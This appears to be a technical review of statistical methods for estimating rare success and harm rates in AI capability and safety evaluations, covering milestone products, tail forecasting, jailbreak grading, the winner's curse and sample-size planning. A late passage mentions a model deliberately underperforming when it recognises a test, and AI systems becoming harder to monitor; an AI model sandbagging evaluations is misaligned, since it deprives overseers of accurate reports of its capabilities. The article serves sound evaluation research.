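If a model fails all of ten or twenty attempts at a hard task, the upper limit on its success rate is still high. Evaluators can learn more by recording how far each attempt got, or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Either approach can estimate success rates so low that a few hundred complete attempts would not reveal them. The extra precision comes from assumptions about how steps or prompts relate to one another, and these assumptions often fail.

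### Multiplying success rates over milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) proposed two methods of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method divides a task into steps that a model has to complete in order. Evaluators run the model several times from the start of each step, with the earlier steps already done for it, and multiply the success rates:

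P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has two steps and the model passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. In 100 complete attempts, about 95 stop at the first step, and there is a 78% chance that none succeeds. Running each step separately 100 times takes about as much computation, because each run covers only part of the task, but lowers the standard error of the estimated success rate from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

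In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) studied both of Phuong and colleagues' methods as Monte Carlo estimators, which estimate a probability by random sampling. They found that both methods have lower variance than sampling complete attempts but introduce bias.

The product of the step pass rates is exact if every step starts from states the model itself reaches, but it can be wrong if evaluators prepare a starting state. Suppose a model settles on an approach at the start of each run. In 10% of runs it picks a good one and then passes each of two steps 90% of the time. In the other runs it never passes either step. It therefore completes the task in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1% of attempts. In the milestone test, it passes the first step 9% of the time and the second step also 9% of the time, because it has to choose an approach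 again from the prepared state. The product is 0.81%, a tenth of the true rate, and more runs would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate. If the second step instead continued from the model's own successful first steps, the model would pass it 90% of the time, and the product would be correct.

The assumption matters even more when the model fails every run at every step. On a four-step task from Phuong and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes these results. If success at one step is independent of success at the others, the 97.5% upper limit on the overall success rate, given each model's forty failures, is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, which corresponds to an 8.8% chance of passing each step.

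But 8.8% is also the upper limit after forty failed complete attempts, so the independence assumption alone lowers the limit by a factor of nearly 1,500. If the four steps always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they all depend on whether the model finds the right technique in that run, the limit would still be 8.8%.

The chance of success over repeated attempts also depends on whether a failure erases the model's progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many single-step attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if each failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures rest on an assumption the test can't check, that the model's success rate from each prepared state is at least as high as it would be in real use, whatever happened earlier in the run.

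### Other routes to success, and expert best-of-N

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten small computer tasks, using GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo and 100 runs for each rate. They first counted a complete attempt as a success only if it passed every step in order, and the milestone interval contained the observed success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, as an evaluator of real harm would, the interval missed the observed rate for seven tasks. The estimate was too low every time, although two of the misses were narrow. Models had skipped steps, done them in another order or found a different solution. The milestone product estimates the chance of success by one route, so it can't support a claim that the model will fail.

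On the tenth task, the milestone estimate depended heavily on the starting state. It was 0.1% when the second step continued from the model's own first steps, which were poor, and 4.3% when it continued from a human-written solution. One of 100 complete attempts succeeded, which is compatible with both estimates because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for steps that the model never passes. Each time the model has to act, it proposes N actions. Evaluators remove duplicates and sort the rest by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert picks the first one that makes progress. If that action is number i on the list, evaluators multiply the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

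These factors add up to 1 over all positions, but they don't measure how often the model would have chosen the action without help. A model that would choose correctly every time still gets a factor of 1/2 at each action, so its estimated chance of success on a ten-action task is 1 in 1,024. The table gives results for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Complete attempts, all steps checked | Complete attempts, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
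|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate a gas volume | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debug a program | 30% | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |

Højmark and colleagues attribute the severe underestimates to the reweighting factor. They suggest using the share of proposed actions that make progress, so that an easy action counts as nearly certain. This gave 98% for the doubling task but only 24% for the gas volume.

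### Letting the scores set the steps

A numerical score can replace handwritten milestones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long or repetitive response. The method draws random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most extreme responses, and generates variations of those prompts that still score above the cutoff. It then repeats this with a higher cutoff. If three successive cutoffs each keep 10% of prompts, and 30 of the last 100 prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%. Each stage starts from cases the previous stage actually reached, which avoids the problem of prepared states. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

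*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar product to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling would take too much compute. Such methods need a score for how close a failure came to success, so they would help little on a cyber range where the model either finds a rare way in or makes no visible progress. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities apply only to the artificial set of prompts they sampled from, and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

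### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability p that each prompt in a test set gets a harmful answer, then forecasts the highest p among a much larger number of prompts. Pass/fail grading discards p, because a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may still get a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. The larger set consists of new prompts, so this method differs from predicting success over more attempts at the same tasks.

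They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score has no upper or lower limit, and it spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. It is −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.

Let S(x) be the share of all possible prompts with a score above x. The method assumes that log S(x) is close to a straight line, ax + b, when x is large. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The forecast for n prompts is Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

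Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b instead, which contradicts the line before it and is probably a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives log n + b. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Suppose the highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts has a p of 1%, the tenth-highest has a p of 0.01%, and the others lie on the line between them. The highest represents about one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth-highest about one in 100. The line then has a ≈ −3.32 and b ≈ −12.0, and every tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent of the worst prompt's p. That p is 10⁻⁴ among 100 prompts, 10⁻² among 1,000, 10⁻¹ among 10,000 and 10^(−0.5), or 32%, among 100,000. With the misprinted sign, the last forecast would be 99.9%.

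The main test used 100,000 model-written prompts on each of 19 topics about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and checked the forecasts on four Claude models. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method.

| Result | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
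|---|---|---|
| Average error, in factors of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a geometric average factor of more than 3,000. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, but the log-normal method hardly improved with more prompts.

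Most of these probabilities were very small, partly because p was the chance of one exact harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate that chance from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling, but it excludes all other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

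They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts is answered once, which is closer to pass@k. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer. When they used 1,000 test prompts to forecast results for up to 500,000 new ones, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

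### What an interval for the forecast would need

Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for these forecasts to later work. An interval would have to cover chance variation in the ten highest scores, the possibility that the tail isn't straight, and errors in the measured probabilities. Prompts unlike those in the test set are a further problem that no calculation from that set can solve.

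Chance variation alone makes the forecast very uncertain. Let m be the number of test prompts, x₁₀ the tenth-highest score, and s the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it. If the tail is exactly straight, (Q(n) − x₁₀)/s has approximately the same distribution as

(log(n/m) + log G)/(H/9),

where G and H are independent sums of ten and nine exponential random numbers with mean 1. In the example above, the 95% interval for the forecast of 32% runs from about 4% to 84%. Even if evaluators knew the line exactly, the highest p among 100,000 new prompts would itself vary, with a 95% range of 18% to 68%.

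Fitting the line to ten points also introduces a bias. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual fitting method makes forecasts too high on average when the tail is straight, which is consistent with only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low. Assigning ranks to the ten scores differently can remove this bias, but not the random error.

The tail may also curve. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the standard general form for scores above a high threshold u:

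P(score > x, given score > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ sets the scale and γ the shape, and the straight line is the limiting case γ = 0. In the example, the line gives a forecast of 32%. A curve through the same highest and tenth-highest scores gives 10% if γ = −0.2 and 76% if γ = 0.2. An estimate of γ from ten scores has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so ten scores are too few to distinguish these three cases. Using more scores would reduce the random error but include prompts farther from the tail, where the approximation may be worse.

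When evaluators estimate p by sampling, a prompt with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 samples, which makes its score minus infinity. Choosing the ten highest estimates also favors prompts that happened to produce more harmful answers than their true p would predict.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this error with importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each is a thousand times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴. At that rate, plain sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers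 in 500 tries. In their experiments, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimate can be too low if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's p by several orders of magnitude. A test set with one wording per request may therefore be a poor guide to p when real users word the same requests differently. Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions for unseen prompts, but they divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests at random between the test set and the new prompts. Nearly every request appeared in both, which made the prediction much easier than it would be for new requests.

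The most dangerous errors occur when the test set lacks an especially effective kind of prompt, because the forecast is then too low. If one prompt in a thousand is of that kind, a test set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 10,000 new prompts would contain about ten. When the test set contains none, the line and any interval around it describe only the ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. The behavior they forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

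Both sets of prompts in that test came from the same source. Real attackers adapt to the model's answers and may write kinds of prompts that no test set contains. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so even an interval that covered every other source of error would depend on that assumption.

### Certain lower bounds for one prompt

For a single prompt, output probabilities can give a lower bound on p with no statistical error. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the chance of that exact response. Adding the chances of several different harmful responses gives this bound. Phuong and colleagues used a simpler version as a last resort, calculating the probability that a model would reproduce a human-written solution.

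Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses with a program that builds a tree of possible responses one token at a time, using the model's internal activations to choose which branches to explore. Once the grader judges a partial response harmful, the program adds that branch's whole probability to the bound and stops exploring it. Choosing branches poorly makes the bound smaller, but the bound is still valid if the grader is right and nothing later in a response can make it harmless again.

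The bounds are usually tiny. In one experiment with a small Llama model, the lower bound on p was 4 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same number of generated tokens found no harmful responses, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 5.2%. The new bound proves that harm is possible but leaves the upper limit at 5.2%. If p were equal to the lower bound, an attacker would need about 1.6 million independent attempts for an even chance of success.

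Each experiment took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 processor, including runs with several sampling settings. That is practical for a few prompts but would take a lot of computing time for thousands. The method also needs the model's internal activations, so outside evaluators who can only send prompts and read replies can't use it. Nazeri and colleagues tested it on responses of at most 128 tokens, far shorter than an agent's run on a cyber range.

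## Dependent attempts, selected strategies and grading errors

Nearly all the intervals described so far assume that the attempts are independent, that evaluators fixed the strategy before seeing the results, and that the grader is always right. If one of these assumptions fails, the interval may be centered on the wrong number, and more attempts only narrow it around that number. Most remedies change how evaluators run and check the test.

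### Attempts that are not fresh draws

Suppose evaluators write one prompt and use it for all 20 attempts at a task. Half of the prompts they might have written succeed 40% of the time and the other half never work, so p averages 20% over prompts. Half the time, the evaluators write a useless prompt, see 20 failures and calculate a 95% upper limit of 14%. That limit is correct for their prompt but is below the average over prompts, so limits calculated this way cover the average only 50% of the time.

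The chance of success within ten attempts also depends on whether the attempts share a prompt. An attacker who reuses one randomly chosen prompt succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 89% for one who writes a new prompt for each attempt. Evaluators should therefore decide which attacker they are modeling before deciding how to use their prompts.

Repeated outputs can be a more extreme version of the same problem. If a cache or a fixed random seed returns the same failed answer 100 times, the evaluators have made only one attempt. The upper limit on p is then 95%, whereas 100 independent failures would give 3%. But if a model refuses in the same words in 97 of 100 independent draws, all 100 count as attempts, and deleting the repeated refusals would inflate its success rate.

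Pass@k can greatly underestimate the chance of success when attempts build on earlier ones. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success on each of its first ten attempts to attack a network, and a 10% chance on each later attempt because it has learned the layout. Evaluators who erase its notes after every attempt would measure a p of 1% and calculate a pass@30 of 26%. An agent that kept its notes would succeed within 30 attempts 89% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues give a similar example, code repair guided by test results.

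### Repeating the whole campaign

For an attacker who learns, the natural unit is a campaign, meaning the whole series of tries from a clean start until success or the end of the budget. Evaluators can measure its success rate as follows:

1. Fix the rules in advance, including the number of tries, what the agent may carry over between them, and when the campaign stops.
2. Run the campaign several times, with no memory or leftover system state from earlier campaigns.
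3. Count each campaign as one success or failure, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from those counts.

If 4 of 10 campaigns of up to 30 tries succeed, the 95% interval for a campaign's success rate is 12% to 74%. Dependence of any kind between tries within a campaign does not affect this interval. For questions about several attackers working independently, the pass@k formulas apply again, with campaigns in place of attempts.

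Ten campaigns of 30 tries would cost up to about $14,000 at $46 a run, the price AISI paid for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, and would count as only ten observations. With human attackers, each campaign also needs new people, because the last team would remember what it learned. The interval also gives no upper limit for longer campaigns, because the agent might make its breakthrough on try 31.

The number of tries does not fully describe an attack campaign. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attack methods on the same 50 harmful requests. The first method revised each request in up to five parallel searches of five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of the requests, while the second got one answer per request and succeeded on 32%. When both could collect up to five answers per request, with the first method limited to one search, the first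 succeeded on 16% and the second on 66%. The first method then had fewer starting points as well as fewer answers, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Each setup was also run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### When one success can be replayed

On a test that never changes, repeating the actions from one successful attempt will succeed again, so the replay script that D'Oro and colleagues built has an expected score equal to pass@k. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark with fixed starting states, the script scored 41.5% and the model it copied scored 32.7%. On their own benchmark, where the starting conditions vary, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. The recorded actions still worked for simple navigation, where the right button was always in the same place, but failed almost completely on tasks that depended on the data.

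A high pass@k on one fixed cyber range may likewise mean that the model found a route that works only on that range. Such a route is still dangerous if many real systems share the same configuration. To support a claim about varied networks, evaluators should draw a configuration at random, make all k attempts at it, and then repeat with another. Changing the configuration for every attempt would overstate success against a single target, as pooling attempts across tasks does.

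Rebuilding the range before each attempt also removes the consequences of failure. On a real network, a failed attempt may trigger an alarm or lock an account. If it does, pass@k overstates what one attacker could achieve against one target.

### Picking the best of several strategies

Evaluators usually try several prompts, tools or scaffolds and report the best result, which tends to overstate the true success rate, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose they try ten strategies, each with a true p of 0.2, and make 50 attempts with each. The expected number of successes is 10 for each strategy, but the highest-scoring of the ten will average 14.5, a success rate of 29%. That rate implies a pass@3 of 64%, when the true value is 49%.

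In this example, the ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit for the winner also exceeds the true 20% too often, in 27% of evaluations instead of at most 5%. With 100 equally good strategies instead of ten, the winner's observed success rate would average about 35%. Making more attempts with each strategy reduces this bias, but slowly. With 500 attempts each, the best of ten would still average nearly 23%.

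The bias appears in real evaluations. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half many times, picked the top entry on one half and rescored it on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's mean score differed by 2.38 percentage points between the halves. Automated prompt search has the same problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of a prompt, and the measured advantage of the best version exceeded its true advantage by about as much as a model of random noise predicted.

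A claim that none of the ten strategies works well needs no such correction. The 95% upper limit for the truly best strategy is at or above its true success rate in at least 95% of evaluations, and the largest of the ten upper limits is at least as high. The largest uncorrected upper limit is therefore valid for the best strategy tried, but not for untried ones.

### Remedies for the winner's curse

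The simplest remedy is to test the winner again:

1. Try the strategies and choose one by any rule.
2. Freeze its prompt, tools, budget and grader.
3. Run new attempts with it, and calculate the result and interval from those alone.

The ordinary interval is valid if evaluators choose a strategy using one set of attempts and then measure it on a separate set. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, point out that this works even if the choice was informal and unrecorded, as it often is in elicitation work. The drawback is that the attempts used for choosing don't count toward the final interval. Evaluators with 500 attempts could use 25 on each of ten strategies and the other 250 on the best one. The margin of error would be about 5 points, but with only 25 attempts per strategy, they would be more likely to choose a worse one.

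If evaluators tuned the strategy on particular tasks, new attempts at those tasks are not enough to support a claim about a broader class of tasks, because the strategy may suit the tuning tasks unusually well. The final test needs tasks that were not used for tuning, which can be hard to set aside when there are few tasks.

Simultaneous intervals don't require the extra attempts. Evaluators calculate a 99.5% interval for each of the ten strategies instead of a 95% one. The chance that any of the ten intervals misses the true value is then at most 5%, so the interval for the selected strategy is valid however evaluators chose that strategy. The intervals are wider, and evaluators have to count every strategy they tried, including the ones they abandoned early.

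Conditional methods instead correct for the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, treat each observed rate as normally distributed with a known standard error s. Let x be the winner's observed rate and r the runner-up's. If the winner's true rate is p, the chance that its observed rate would exceed x, given that it exceeded r, is

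[1 − Φ((x − p)/s)] / [1 − Φ((r − p)/s)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lower end of the 95% interval is the p that makes this 2.5%, and the upper end is the p that makes it 97.5%.

This interval is almost the same as the ordinary one when the winning strategy is far ahead, but it can be extremely wide when the lead is narrow, because luck among much weaker strategies could also produce a narrow lead. Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that limits the width by first calculating a very cautious simultaneous interval and then applying the conditional method within it.

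The table compares these methods when the best of ten strategies has 15 successes in 50 attempts and the runner-up has 13. The conditional and hybrid intervals use a normal approximation, and a tenth of the hybrid interval's allowed error goes to its first step.

| Method | 95% interval for the winner's p | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Clopper-Pearson | 18% to 45% | Ignores the selection |
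| Simultaneous | 14% to 51% | Wider; needs a full list of strategies |
| Conditional | 0% to 42% | Nearly useless lower limit in a close race |
| Hybrid | 8% to 42% | More complicated; valid only on average over possible winners |
| 50 fresh attempts, 10 of which succeed | 10% to 34% | 50 more attempts |

If the runner-up had only 7 successes, the conditional interval would be 16% to 43%.

Neufeld and colleagues still prefer conditional intervals, because simultaneous ones can fail when the wrong candidate wins. In one of their simulations, one candidate was four standard errors better than the others. Simultaneous 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when another candidate won by luck. For a capability claim, validity on average is often enough, and a lower limit of zero is of little use. Unlike fresh attempts, the conditional method also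 requires a written selection rule and a good normal approximation, so it works poorly when successes are rare.

Newer methods reduce some of these drawbacks. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add randomness to the choice of winner, which gives shorter intervals but sometimes selects a slightly worse candidate. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes simultaneous intervals that concentrate on the winner and its closest rivals.

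When many strategies are tested on the same tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse by resampling. They draw m of the N tasks with replacement, find the highest-scoring strategy in that resample, and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score in the resample. They average this difference over thousands of resamples and multiply the average by √(m/N). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

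In their split-half test, the correction reduced the average discrepancy for the winner from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation with known true scores, it reduced the bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction therefore improves the estimate, but an interval is still needed. For SWE-bench Verified, they also used resamples of 268 of the 500 tasks, although their theory requires the resample size m to be a small fraction of the total N.

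Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, evaluate the selection procedure instead of a single winning strategy. They freeze a shortlist of strategies and repeatedly split a separate set of tasks in two, using one part to weight the strategies and the other to score them. Their intervals account for both steps. But in their main experiments, the weights hardly favored the better strategies. With such weights, two strategies with true success rates of 10% and 40% would give a weighted result of about 27%, while someone who used only the better one would get 40%. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would therefore need weights that favor the better strategies much more strongly.

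### False successes

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A model that can never do the task would appear to have a pass@100 of 63%, and a larger test would narrow the uncertainty around that figure without correcting it. Grading errors inflate pass@100 less if they are concentrated in a few tasks. If the check for one task in a hundred always passes and the other checks make no errors, average pass@100 rises by at most one percentage point.

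Nguyen and colleagues show how much the grader can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, with no attack and no change of wording, and counted a request as successful if any answer was. They used three graders:

| Grader | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Refusal matching (passes any answer without a listed refusal phrase) | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
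| Qwen3-30B with a stricter scoring guide | 50% |

With one answer per request, all three graders reported 0%. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request, which refusal matching would count as successes. An informal manual review put the success rate at about 42%, close to the strictest grader's figure. But Nguyen and colleagues had not validated that grader, and the review relied on one author's judgment. The 100% figure is clearly wrong as a measure of useful harmful help, but the study can't establish the right figure precisely.

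A stricter grader doesn't always give the lower score. For one attack method, averaged over three models, refusal matching gave 96.0% and the Qwen3 grader 2.7%. For another, the classifier gave 0% and the Qwen3 grader 37.3%. Graders may define success differently. Their error rates can also depend on the kind of answer, so error rates measured on one attack may not apply to another.

### Correcting for the grader

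If evaluators know a grader's error rates, they can correct p before calculating pass@k. Let t be the share of true successes that the grader passes, and f the share of true failures that it passes. The share of all attempts that it passes is then

a = t × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (a − f)/(t − f).

Evaluators can estimate the grader's true positive rate, t, and false positive rate, f, from a sample of attempts that people have labelled. Suppose the grader passes 3 of 200 attempts, t is 95% and f is 1%. Correcting for grading errors lowers the estimated success rate per attempt, p, from 1.5% to 0.53%, and the estimate of pass@100 from 78% to 41%.

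This correction is fragile when success is rare. If the 1% estimate of f comes from 3 false passes among 300 labelled failures, its 95% interval is 0.2% to 2.9%. Across that range, the corrected pass@100 falls from 75% to zero, even before allowing for chance variation in the 3 passes out of 200.

It is better to check the 3 passes by hand, and to do the same for every counted success in other evaluations. This takes little work when successes are rare. If the checks are right, no false successes remain, and a lower limit calculated from the confirmed ones is valid even if the grader missed others. Checking a random sample of the passes is not enough for pass@k, because one unchecked false success can make a task count as solved.

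An upper limit has to allow for successes that the grader missed. Suppose none of 200 attempts is a confirmed success, and the grader correctly passed all 60 known successes in a labelled set. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each of two bounds, at most 1.8% of attempts are successes that the grader would pass, and it passes at least 94% of true successes. The 95% upper limit on p, the success rate per attempt, is therefore 1.8%/0.94, or 1.9%. For pass@10 the limit is 18%, compared with 14% for a perfect grader. This assumes that the labelled successes resemble the ones the model would produce. If the grader would reject an unusual but correct solution, people also need to read a random sample of the attempts it marked as failures.

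When runs stop at the first success, evaluators need to check each reported success as it happens. A false success ends the run early and may prevent a real one later, so evaluators should continue the run after rejecting a false success.

Grading errors also make the winner's curse worse. If evaluators choose the strategy with the highest graded score, they favor strategies whose failures the grader marks as successes. Grading fresh attempts with the same grader would repeat that error. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different final grader from the one that guided the search, where possible.

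## Planning and reporting a capability claim

The choices evaluators make before the first attempt largely determine what a capability test can show. They need to decide which claim to make, work out how many attempts it requires and check whether they can run that many. If they can't, they can plan for a weaker claim instead of finding out afterward that the results don't support the one they wanted.

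### How many attempts a claim needs

To claim that a model can't do a task, evaluators have to choose the number of attempts, k, that a real attacker could make and the highest acceptable chance of success, d. They can choose k by dividing the attacker's budget by the price of an attempt. At the prices AISI paid on The Last Ones, $10,000 would buy about 217 attempts with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

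The acceptable d depends on how bad a success would be and on how many attackers there are. If 20 attackers work independently and each has a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Which values of p are worrying depends on k. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, pass@k is always between 63% and 100% of the smaller of kp and 1. An attacker with k attempts is therefore more likely than not to succeed once p reaches 1/k.

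If every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). Setting this equal to d gives the number of attempts needed, all of them failures:

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d).

| Attempts in the claim (k) | To show pass@k is at most 50% | At most 10% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 29 | 299 |
| 10 | 44 | 285 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 433 | 2,844 | 29,808 |

For d = 10%, n is always about 28 times k, so evaluators who pay the same price per attempt as the attacker have to spend about 28 times the attacker's budget. Ruling out a 10% chance of success for an attacker with $10,000 would cost about $284,000.

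These numbers allow no successes, even though a model well below the limit may occasionally succeed. Suppose 285 attempts are planned to show that pass@10 is at most 10%, and the model's true p is 0.1%, which makes its pass@10 only 1%. There is still a 25% chance of at least one success, which would rule out the claim under this plan. A plan that allows one success needs 451 attempts, and this model would then have a 92% chance of having at most one success.

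Evaluators have to choose between the two plans in advance. If they start with 285 attempts and extend to 451 only after seeing one success, a model with a pass@10 of exactly 10% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

Some stopping rules allow the number of attempts to depend on the results. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that stops testing when the credible interval for a model's performance is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% with little effect on the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, and it records why it stopped each time. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the hierarchical Bayesian model behind optstop.

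For a best-of-attempts claim, the precision target should apply to pass@k rather than to the per-attempt success rate p, because a narrow interval for p can correspond to a very wide one for pass@k.

With several tasks, evaluators also have to decide how to divide the attempts among them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a pass@k evaluation has two sample sizes, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task, and that tables of required sample sizes count only the tasks. If all attempts fail, 285 attempts split equally among a fixed set of tasks are enough to show that average pass@10 on those tasks is at most 10%. To show the same for all tasks of that kind, evaluators need at least 29 randomly drawn tasks with ten attempts at each, or 290 attempts. The stronger claim therefore takes almost no extra computing time, and the main work is writing 29 good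 tasks.

### What successes and failures prove

One checked success proves that a task is possible with that setup, but a claim about reliability needs more evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's lower limit of 78% for the per-attempt success rate on Zero Energy is enough for a strong reliability claim, because a model with that rate would succeed at least once in two independent attempts 95% of the time.

Failures support much weaker claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the control model, failed every run on the same range. Twelve straight failures would still be consistent with a p of up to 22% and a pass@10 of up to 92%.

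Failures are also evidence only about the setup tested, including the exact version of the model. After Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A claim that "Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower" would have become false even though the model's name hadn't changed.

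No uncertainty interval covers what a model could achieve with a stronger setup. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed token budget can understate capabilities more as models advance, because newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

An interval doesn't account for deliberate underperformance. If a model recognizes a test and holds back, its success rate p is lower in the test than in real use, and running more attempts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong p. Such underperformance may become harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

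### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit doesn't tell decision-makers how much more confident they should be that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches this by comparing two possibilities, an unsafe model with a higher rate of harmful answers and an acceptable one with a lower rate. After n harmless answers, the odds that the model is the unsafe one are multiplied by

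[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result of an evaluation could shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a result with no harmful answers.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the same number as in the AdvBench benchmark, and sets the lower rate at half the higher one. The table assumes the two possibilities were equally likely before the test.

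| Rates compared | Evidence from 520 harmless answers | Chance that the model is unsafe, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits (odds divided by 14) | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.375 bits (odds divided by 1.3) | 44% |

The same clean result is therefore fairly strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. In both cases, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. At that rate, 100 new prompts of the same kind would still have a 44% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

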